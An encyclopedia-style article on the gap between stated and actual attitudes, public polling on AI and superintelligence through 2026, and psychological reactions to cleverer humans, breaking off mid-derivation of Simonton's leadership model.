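# Human attitudes toward minds more intelligent than humans, and how stated acceptance of AI holds up

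## What counts as an attitude toward a cleverer mind, and how it can be tested

Attitudes toward more intelligent minds are people's favourable or unfavourable evaluations of beings that think better than they do. Today those beings are chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but people can also hold such attitudes toward gifted people, enhanced humans and imagined extraterrestrials. People express these attitudes in surveys and conversation. When they meet a better performer, they also take or ignore its advice, and pay for its work or rate it lower. What people say does not always match what they do, and social psychologists were debating such mismatches over race, religion and cheating in class decades before chatbots existed.

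An AI is superhuman at a task if it outperforms people at that task, even if it does badly at others, just as a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can do almost nothing else. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, AI systems outperform people at many intellectual tasks, so someone who uses one to write a program or explain a symptom may already be dealing with a system that does the job better than a person would. These systems are still some way from superintelligence. How someone responds to a superhuman diagnostic tool is therefore good evidence of their attitude toward that tool, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a superintelligence.

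### Stated, implicit and revealed measures

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers infer it, most simply by asking people. The answers are stated measures. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), for example, includes a survey item that asks respondents to rate "I believe that AI will improve my life" from one to ten. A colleague who says over lunch that she would happily see an AI doctor has also given a stated measure.

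An implicit measure infers an attitude from how quickly people sort items, without asking their opinion. When sorting playing cards quickly, for example, people find it easier to pile hearts with diamonds than with clubs because hearts and diamonds are both red. The implicit association test, the best-known measure of this type, applies the same principle to pairings such as "robot" and "pleasant".

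A revealed measure is a choice with real consequences, such as whether a sick person books a doctor or a machine when her clinic offers both.

The lunchtime remark may be as good a guide to the attitude as the booking. In *Not all attitudes are created equal*, Sechrest (2010) argued that observers infer attitudes only from behaviour, and that the dispute is over what counts as behaviour. If answering a question counts, an attitude-behaviour gap is a mismatch between two acts in different situations, and either act could be misleading. For example, if an employee uses an AI every day because her employer insists on it, her answer to a pollster would be the better guide to what she thinks of it.

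### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

Between 1930 and 1932, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, when the country restricted Chinese immigration and prejudice was open. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a University of Frankfurt lecture on the study, reports that they visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafés. One of these 251 establishments, an auto-camp, turned them away. LaPiere judged that they received more than ordinary consideration in 72 of the restaurants and cafés.

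Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" About half replied. Of those 128, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. LaPiere also put the question to places the couple had never visited. Of the 128 that replied, 113 answered no, 14 were unsure and one answered yes, so the visits do not seem to have caused the refusals.

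Critics have identified several problems with the study. The clerk who served the couple may not have been the owner who answered the letter. LaPiere, a white academic, was usually with the couple, which may have affected how they were treated, although they were served 31 times without him. The couple were also well dressed and charming and spoke unaccented English, while a proprietor reading "members of the Chinese race" may have pictured someone quite different. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere found a gap between people's true attitudes, meaning their tendencies to act, and whatever a questionnaire measures, rather than the gap between attitudes and behaviour that the study is usually taken to show.

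The pattern has nonetheless reappeared. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 replication by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson with bed-and-breakfast owners. Owners declined or ignored emailed honeymoon requests more often when the sender appeared to be a man with a male partner. When the researchers telephoned a different set of owners, all of them accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. Refusing is easier in writing, and an opinion poll about AI is more like the letter and the email than a request made in person at the front desk.

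Most other studies were consistent with LaPiere's result. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating, let them score their own tests, and found virtually no correlation between their stated attitudes and how much they cheated. By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies comparing stated attitudes with observed behavior. Allan Wicker reviewed these studies in 1969 and reported that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero", on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. He also doubted that people have stable attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

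### Matching the question to the act

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein gave the reply that eventually prevailed. Any act has a target, an action, a context and a time. After reviewing the research, they concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only if the measures of both correspond, at least in target and action. Wicker's studies had typically tried to predict one narrow act, such as agreeing to pose for a photograph, from a broad attitude, such as feelings about a racial group.

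A 1979 study by Davidson and Jaccard, reproduced in *Attitudes and Behaviour*, shows how much wording matters. They measured married women's attitudes at four levels of detail and correlated each with the women's use of oral contraceptives over the next two years.

| Attitude measured | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| Toward birth control | .08 |
| Toward oral contraceptives | .32 |
| Toward using oral contraceptives | .53 |
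| Toward using them during the next two years | .57 |

Most of the gain comes from naming the product and then the action. Adding the time period does little. Ajzen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude matched the behaviour. Attitudes toward the specific behaviour correlated .54 with that behaviour, and general attitudes only .13. Squaring those correlations shows that specific attitudes account for about 29% of the variation in behaviour and general attitudes for less than 2%, so even a matched question leaves most of the variation unexplained.

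Broad attitudes predict broad patterns of behaviour better than they predict single acts. When Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about 100 religious behaviours, general attitudes toward religion predicted individual behaviours poorly but correlated between .61 and .71 with the total across all 100.

The question "Do you trust AI?" is about an entire technology and specifies no action, place or time. "Will you follow this diagnosis?", asked in a clinic, specifies all four elements: a target (this diagnosis), an action (following it), a place (this clinic) and a time (now). By Ajzen and Fishbein's reasoning, answers to the broad question should be poor predictors of whether a given patient follows a given diagnosis, though they might predict reasonably well how often that patient uses AI across many different occasions. A patient who says she distrusts AI but follows the diagnosis has not contradicted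 herself, because her answer was about AI in general.

Surveys often measure trust in AI without measuring whether people would act on it. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 48.5% of some 13,500 patients were confident that AI would improve health care, 43.6% trusted it to provide accurate information about their diagnosis, and 41.8% trusted it on their response to therapy. Agreement fell slightly as the questions became more specific to the patient. But even the most specific question was about trust, so it is a poor match for a patient's decision about whether to take the tablets.

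### Hypothetical bias and social desirability bias

A well-matched question can still produce wrong answers. A correlation measures whether people who profess more also do more, so it doesn't detect an error that affects everyone equally. If every respondent promised to pay a fifth more than they later paid, the correlation between promise and payment would still be perfect.

Economists who study such shifts use the term hypothetical bias for the error people make when they choose in an imagined setting instead of a real one. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that, according to meta-analyses, this bias distorts what people say they would pay by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13. The low end comes from Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, which found an average bias of 21%, larger for expensive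 and specialty products. The bias is often negligible in health experiments but regularly large in consumer and transport experiments.

People usually exaggerate their responses to things they want, but they can understate their responses to things they dread. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, participants bid money to avoid eating unpleasant foods, first hypothetically and then for real, and the real bids were higher. Everyone bid in that order, but repetition tends to make people consistent, which would have shrunk the difference. In surveys about AI, people will therefore overstate their enthusiasm if encountering a cleverer mind turns out to be appealing, and understate their reluctance if it turns out to be unpleasant.

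Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Unlike hypothetical bias, it arises from having an audience, though the two can work together. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people making hypothetical choices overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for an ordinary voucher. The experimenters' explanation was that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and in a survey they can do so without spending any money. According to *Sensitive questions in surveys*, misreporting on delicate subjects is common and largely situational, depending on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey works.

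Admitting to using AI may seem lazy in one office while refusing to use it may seem backward in another, so it is not obvious which answer looks good. One way to find out is a list experiment, in which respondents see several statements and report only how many are true of them, not which ones. The researcher adds the sensitive statement to only some people's lists, and the difference in the average count estimates the share of people it applies to. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked 504 people outright whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study and gave 1,996 others the lists. A clearly higher figure from the lists would suggest that people hide their use when asked directly.

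People can give wrong answers about themselves even without an imagined setting or an audience. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the main reason they wanted AI help with writing, yet urgency had almost no relation to the choices they made. Effort predicted those choices best, with a correlation of about .60. People had ranked effort close behind urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06), so they were wrong mainly about urgency, and they had no evident motive to lie.

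### The two directions of the gap

The proprietors in LaPiere's study served the Chinese couple but wrote six months later that they would turn Chinese guests away, so their words were less welcoming than their conduct. *Attitudes and Behaviour* notes that research on race since the 1980s has often found the opposite. Many white people describe themselves as unprejudiced, while landlords still discriminate against applicants with Arab or Black names. Both patterns are possible with AI, and testing for each requires different evidence.

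A man might tell an interviewer that he would take the advice of any AI with a better record than his doctor. If he later sees that an AI has the better record and follows the doctor's advice instead, he has rejected AI advice that he said he would accept. A test of this must show him both records, because otherwise his refusal could be ordinary caution. It also needs a comparison with human advice, because some people ignore everyone's advice. A buyer would show the same gap between words and behavior by saying that only quality counts and then paying less for an identical picture after learning that an AI made it.

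If people rely on an AI system after saying they do not trust it, usage logs and records of accepted recommendations should show this. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants reported lower trust on average in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. This is suggestive, but the cases were written and no patient could be harmed, so the acceptances do not establish a revealed preference. Reliance can also be consistent with wariness. A wary user may have no alternative, or may distrust what AI will do to society but see no harm in using it to correct spelling.

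Either finding is stronger when the stated attitudes and the behavior come from the same people. *The efficiency-gain illusion* compares the stated preferences of one sample with the recorded AI use of another, which can show a gap between groups but cannot identify individuals whose behavior contradicted what they said. Averages can also hide the gap completely. If half of a population says it trusts AI and half relies on it, the totals match, even if everyone who relies on AI said they did not trust it.

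Stated attitudes toward superintelligence cannot yet be tested against behavior. Haghani and colleagues point out that when an experiment offers something not available on any market, there may be no real choices to compare with people's answers. People will answer anyway. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about a law he had invented, and 70% of them claimed an opinion on it. Even a sincere opinion about superintelligence has to rest on secondhand information, and such opinions predict behavior weakly. In an experiment by Regan and Fazio that Ajzen and colleagues recount, people's stated interest in several kinds of puzzle correlated .51 and .54 with what they later chose to play if they had tried the puzzles, but .22 and .20 if they had only read descriptions and seen solved examples.

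## What people tell pollsters about AI smarter than humans

In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans said AI was developing too fast, and most opposed building superhuman AI before anyone had shown it to be safe. Most had also used AI. These answers are compatible because they address different questions. Headline writers often merge four of them: whether AI is or will be smarter than people, whether companies should build such a system, whether the respondent would use it, and whether it should have authority over anyone. Someone can think AI is already smarter than they are, wish nobody had built it, use it every day, and still refuse to let it decide their mortgage application.

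### Whether AI is smarter than people

Americans are split on whether AI already thinks better than the average person. In July 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI's current ability to think with the average person's, and 33% said AI was better, 29% worse and 25% about the same.

The answers depended on which human AI was compared with. Respondents put AI far ahead of the average toddler and roughly level with the average college professor. They rated it above Donald Trump by 52% to 19% and above Joe Biden by 51% to 17%. Of the 14 individuals on the list, including the respondent, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was rated above AI. Some of these ratings plainly reflect dislike. Respondents favoured AI over humans in general by 4 points, but over Democrats by 13 and over Republicans by 15, which is hard to explain as estimates of intelligence.

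Answers also varied with the type of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% worse, while on creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that Americans rate AI below people on every task that the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026. The share who call AI worse fell by seven points for driving and five for giving medical advice, but most of those who changed their minds now say only that AI does "about as well" as people.

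More people expect AI to become smarter than humans eventually. Of 2,177 adult citizens YouGov surveyed in February and March 2026, 19% said some technology was already more intelligent than people, another 46% thought this was likely to happen, and 23% thought it unlikely. According to YouGov, twice as many Americans now say computers are more intelligent than people as did in 2022. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says most surveys of AI opinion are snapshots, and names YouGov's repeated question about robots surpassing human intelligence as one of the few exceptions.

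### Whether companies should build it

The most detailed survey on building superhuman AI comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, first giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, then asking about benefits as well as risks. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

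The 64% includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who want a permanent ban. The institute published separate figures for these groups on expert-level AI: 40% wanted development halted until the technology was proven safe and controllable, and 17% wanted it never to happen. Most people who objected to expert-level AI could therefore change their minds if given that proof. About half of the respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, so many of those who objected to it thought it was coming soon.

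The institute says its survey is, to its knowledge, the first large public one on such systems, but Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 about machines that outperform people at most work, and published the results in 2019. That was before the public had chatbots, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Other pollsters have also found majorities against superintelligence, or little support for it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The polling firm Public First found that 23%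 of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea.

It is less clear that people object to the intelligence itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked US adults whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. More chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who opposes a company's plan to build a superintelligence may be wary of the machine, the company or whoever gets to use the machine, and a single question about building it can't show which.

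### Stop, slow or pause

In September 2026, after warnings from prominent figures in the industry, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI. People's answers depended heavily on the options they were given.

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, which asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September about the speed of AI development. Quinnipiac instead asked people to choose among four options for what US AI companies should do. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll about a specific bill.

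| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Common Dreams | A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Companies building superintelligence | 58% opposed |

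Polls from the same month could be used to argue for or against the bill. A supporter could cite the two-thirds of voters who want a pause, while an opponent could cite the seven in ten Americans who did not choose "stop" when given the option.

The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac offered a middle option, while a yes-or-no question about a bill does not. People who want companies to slow down will often choose a pause if the only alternative is nothing. If everyone who chose "stop" also backed the bill, support would reach 68% if 38 of the 47 percentage points who chose "slow down" backed it too. The two polls covered different populations (voters and all adults), so this sum is only illustrative, but it shows that both results can be right. Like Quinnipiac, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow development but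 not stop it.

Respondents to the bill poll must have been judging somebody's summary of the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the poll on 10 September, 13 days before *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) covered the bill's launch. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and set prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. A voter who likes the pause but dislikes the permanent ban can give only one answer for the whole bill. Polls that accompany a political campaign can show whether a proposal sounds attractive, but they are poor evidence of how many people want each part of it.

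When a survey lets people endorse several options, many do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated AI development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. For these people, "pause" and "slow" seem to be two ways of asking for caution.

Changes to the phrasing alone have had smaller effects. In 2023, after an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause on some AI research, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. The research organisation Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 US adults a more neutral version. Its question said that "some" leaders had signed, while one of YouGov's had mentioned more than 1,000, and it added that other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. The drop of seven to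 ten points is much smaller than the 38-point gap between Quinnipiac's "stop" and the Sanders/Casar bill.

### Measuring worry

Questions about catastrophe are just as sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's poll of February and March 2026 found that 41% were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording, since it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat to survival than about something that will end the human race. Events between the polls may account for part of it, but when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the share who said more harm barely changed between March (55%) and September (53%).

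"Concerned" is also ambiguous, as Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023. Respondents may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. In Rethink Priorities' polling, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. Asked about daily life, 72% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. These figures are old and people have since become more pessimistic, but the distinction between thinking something possible and worrying about it is still useful. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

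Poll results on whether AI is good or harmful can vary widely with the question and the answers offered. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 39% said that AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac's September poll, which reported no middle category, found 53% for more harm and 34% for more good. The middle option seems to attract more of the optimists than of the pessimists, although Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life. Barrab reports in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* that 56% of the 2,011 registered voters HarrisX interviewed in July had a favourable view of AI. Someone who likes using a chatbot but fears for the job market could honestly tell Gallup that AI does more harm than good and tell HarrisX that they view it favourably.

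Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids most of these problems. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who are more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, as chatbots reached the general public, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, despite the much larger gains in AI's abilities that followed. But the share who are more excited has fallen from 18% in 2021 to 9%.

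### Using AI and letting it decide

Far more Americans use AI than would let it make major decisions about people unsupervised. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. In *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, they report that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said that AI should play no part.

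Some respondents fall between those positions and would accept AI as an assistant. For hiring, 34% would let it help but not make the final decision, and 26% would for parole. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the Rutgers report, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." Using AI doesn't always reflect enthusiasm either, since 31% of employed adults say their job requires it.

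People's reluctance to put AI in charge doesn't seem to come only from thinking it makes too many mistakes. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whom people would rely on to read a medical scan if AI were proven to be more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% would knowingly give up accuracy. The 81% are harder to interpret, because a human might catch some of the AI's errors even if the AI is more accurate overall. Patients may also want a person they can question or blame.

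People trust AI less to make judgements than to provide information. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. People who have reservations about AI in one setting also seem to have them in others. In March 2026, CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reported that respondents who didn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it to analyse intelligence.

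Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and only 10% to decide whom to vote for.

### Party and frequency of use

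Democrats are now warier of AI than Republicans on most questions, and the change is recent. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. The national average stayed at 46%, so it doesn't show the shift. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast.

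The parties differ less on what to do about AI. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation, and in the AP-NORC poll similar shares of both gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. The change of administration may have altered whom each party trusts with AI without altering what people want done with it.

People who use AI more expect more from it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

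| Use in the past month | Expect a positive impact on the US | Expect a negative impact | Say government has regulated too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| A few times or less | 14% | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 29% | 63% |

Either using AI makes people like it or people who like it use it more, and a survey at one moment can't tell which. Even among frequent users, optimists only equal pessimists, and most still want more regulation. Worry barely varies with use. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users described themselves as worried, against half of all adults. (Whether people's heavy use of AI discredits their stated worries is a separate argument.)

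Familiarity with AI evidently doesn't produce acceptance on its own, since young adults use it more than older adults but are more pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of adults under 30 were frequent users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of the older group. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

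The share of frequent AI users a poll finds depends partly on how it recruits people. Rutgers reported that 27% of Americans used AI every day, while Annenberg, in overlapping weeks, found that 16% used it almost every day. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, which selects people at random. Rutgers filled quotas with online volunteers, who probably spend more time on computers than most people, although the researchers weighted the results for internet use. Annenberg's figure had been 22% in the spring, so it is not certain that use is rising steadily.

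### Where acceptance is the majority view

Outside North America and Europe, majorities often say they accept AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Overall, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before, and majorities agreed in most of the countries. But 52% said that such products made them nervous, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements.

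Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of them were nervous. Excitement also exceeded nervousness in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, while nervousness exceeded excitement in most North American and European countries. In India, nervousness rose 14 points in a year and excitement rose only two.

Acceptance of AI at work is higher in countries where more employees use it. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI, and that trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it. The online samples overrepresent educated city-dwellers in some emerging economies, including Nigeria, so the true contrast may be smaller, although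 the researchers report that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education.

One possible reason for the contrast is trust in government regulation. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. People who expect their government to restrain a technology have less reason to fear it. But these countries also differ in wealth, politics and local job markets, so the survey can't isolate the effect of trust.

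These results do not show that majorities anywhere would welcome a superintelligence. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", and a Malaysian who likes a translation app has not expressed a view on machines smarter than humans. The closest thing to an American majority in favour of AI also concerns a specific use, medical research. It was the only one of the 13 areas in Annenberg's two surveys where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%.

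### Whether respondents invent their opinions

People gave opinions on Sam Gill's invented law, so their answers about superintelligence, which also doesn't exist, may be unreliable. Rethink Priorities warned that its own 2023 poll might have collected "pseudo-opinions" because the subject was new and complicated.

Many people know little about AI. In March 2026, 34% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about it, and 19% said "hardly anything". Public First found that 44% were unaware that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence. When Rutgers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, the average score was 48%, about what random guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Giving people definitions first, as the Future of Life Institute did, helps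 them understand the question but may also suggest an answer.

If people made up their answers on the spot, those answers should change when someone asks again. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. Their expectations of AI's impact on the country over the next ten years correlated .64 between the two surveys, whereas random answers would have produced a correlation near zero. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month were about as consistent, with a correlation of .66. This comparison slightly favors the opinions, because people's actual use of AI can change between spring and summer, which would lower the second correlation.

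Different pollsters also get similar results when they ask roughly the same question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who say so at 63% in February. An Economist/YouGov poll found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC found 64% in September. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did. Almost everyone in AP-NORC's results gave a definite answer, yet the share saying "too fast" was practically the same. More people in the AP-NORC poll called the pace about right (27%, compared with 19% for Pew) or too slow (8%, compared with 2%). If some people gave an opinion only because they felt pressed to, they seem to have chosen one of those two answers rather than "too fast."

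This evidence is much stronger for AI in general than for superintelligence. Annenberg did not ask the same people twice about machines smarter than humans. Polls on that subject could also agree because most people choose the careful-sounding answer when they know little. "Not until it is proven safe" sounds prudent for any product, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing, and recommend more tracking studies and better-tested measures.

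Respondents react to events, at least local ones. Between Annenberg's two surveys, four months apart, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and it rose just as much among those who answered both surveys. Respondents' expectations of AI's effect on the country did not measurably change over that period.

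## How people respond to cleverer humans, enhanced humans and alien life

Nobody has met a superintelligence, but almost everyone has a sibling, classmate or colleague who outperforms them at something. Psychologists have studied reactions to such people for decades, and have more recently studied reactions to people with enhanced brains and to news of life beyond Earth. Some of these reactions come from competition for status, jobs or partners, so they may not apply to machines. Others arise because a much cleverer mind is hard to follow, which could also be true of a machine.

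### When someone close does better

In the 1980s the American psychologist Abraham Tesser developed the self-evaluation maintenance model to explain why people sometimes boast about a friend's success and sometimes resent it. He assumed that people want to think well of themselves, and that another person's success can make this easier or harder. Through reflection, people feel better by association, like a father who tells strangers about his daughter's medal. Through comparison, they feel worse because their own performance looks poor beside the other person's.

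Another person's success can bring pride or envy, depending on how well that person performs, how close the relationship is, and how much the skill matters to the observer's self-image. Better performance and a closer relationship strengthen both reactions, which is why a sister's prize affects people more than a stranger's. The importance of the skill determines which reaction is stronger. If the skill is central to the observer's self-image, comparison outweighs reflection and the success hurts. Otherwise, the success is a source of pride.

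Suppose Clare wins a national short-story prize. If her sister Ruth is a dentist who has never wanted to write, Ruth will probably tell her patients about it. If Ruth has spent ten years writing stories that nobody will publish, the prize will hurt more than if a stranger had won it. Ruth can make it hurt less by changing any of the three variables. She can see less of Clare, decide that dentistry was always her real vocation, or narrow the gap in performance, either by writing better stories or by refusing to help Clare with the next one.

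Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested that last possibility in *Some Effects of Task Relevance and Friendship on Helping* (1980). Male students who had just done badly at a word-guessing game chose clues for a friend and for strangers. Students who were told the task was only a game helped their friends more, but those who were told it tested important skills tended to give their friends harder clues than they gave strangers. A survey would probably miss this gap between attitudes and behaviour, since few people would tell an interviewer that they hope their friends do worse than strangers.

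How important a skill is to someone should also affect how they respond to a machine that has it. A translator has more reason than a dentist to mind that software translates well. Researchers have since tested whether help from AI threatens people's self-image. It is less clear what closeness to a machine would mean. If machines are not close to people in Tesser's sense, their success should cause little envy or pride, just as few runners feel inadequate because a car is faster. That could change when an employer starts comparing a worker's output with a machine's, because the worker can no longer avoid the comparison.

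### Tall poppies and people who hide their success

Australians call conspicuous high achievers "tall poppies" and have a reputation for disparaging them. In *Attitudes Towards the High Achiever* (1989), the psychologist Norman Feather asked South Australian secondary school students to read about a pupil whose performance dropped. The students were more pleased when a high achiever fell than when an average pupil did. They were also more pleased when the high achiever fell to the middle of the class than to the bottom, so they seem to have wanted equality more than humiliation. Feather's later research found that people take less pleasure in a fall if they think the achiever earned the success.

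High achievers often expect this reaction. In *The Perils of Outperformance* (1999), Julie Exline and Marci Lobel reviewed research on people who feel uncomfortable about doing better than someone else. They argued that outperformers feel this discomfort only when they believe that another person is making the comparison, believe that it threatens that person, and care about the consequences for that person, the relationship or themselves. Outperformers who feel this way may hide their grades, put their success down to luck or avoid the subject.

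If clever people hide their ability, others rarely see how much cleverer they are, so everyday experience may make people seem more comfortable with superior minds than they would be if they saw the full difference. A chatbot has no friendships to protect by hiding its ability, although its developers can train it to sound modest.

The pleasure people take in seeing a high achiever, or "tall poppy", fail seems to depend more on human rivalry. Someone who laughs when an AI system fails at simple arithmetic may feel something similar, but the system has not fallen in rank the way a top student can. People who resent unearned status are more likely to resent the owners of AI companies than the software.

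### Why leaders can seem too clever

People may also respond less well to a very intelligent person because they can't follow that person's thinking. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a mathematical theory of how intelligence affects a person's influence in a group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) sets out the theory as four models, each adding an assumption to the one before.

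Simonton assumes that people accept influence from anyone who solves problems better than they do. A leader with an IQ of 100 is cleverer than 50% of the population, one with 116 than 84%, and one with 132 than 98%. A higher IQ therefore always helps a leader gain influence, but each extra point adds less.

He then assumed that people can understand someone only up to about 16 IQ points above them, which is one standard deviation on the scale he used. On that assumption, people with IQs below 116 would not understand a leader with an IQ of 132. If comprehension were all that mattered, the best IQ for a leader would be 108, since more people fall between 92 and 108 than in any other band of that width.

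Leaders also have to deal with cleverer people, who can criticise them. Simonton therefore subtracted the share of the group that is more intelligent than the leader from the share that is less intelligent but can still follow. Let z be the number of standard deviations between the leader's IQ and the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group below that point. The leader's influence is then

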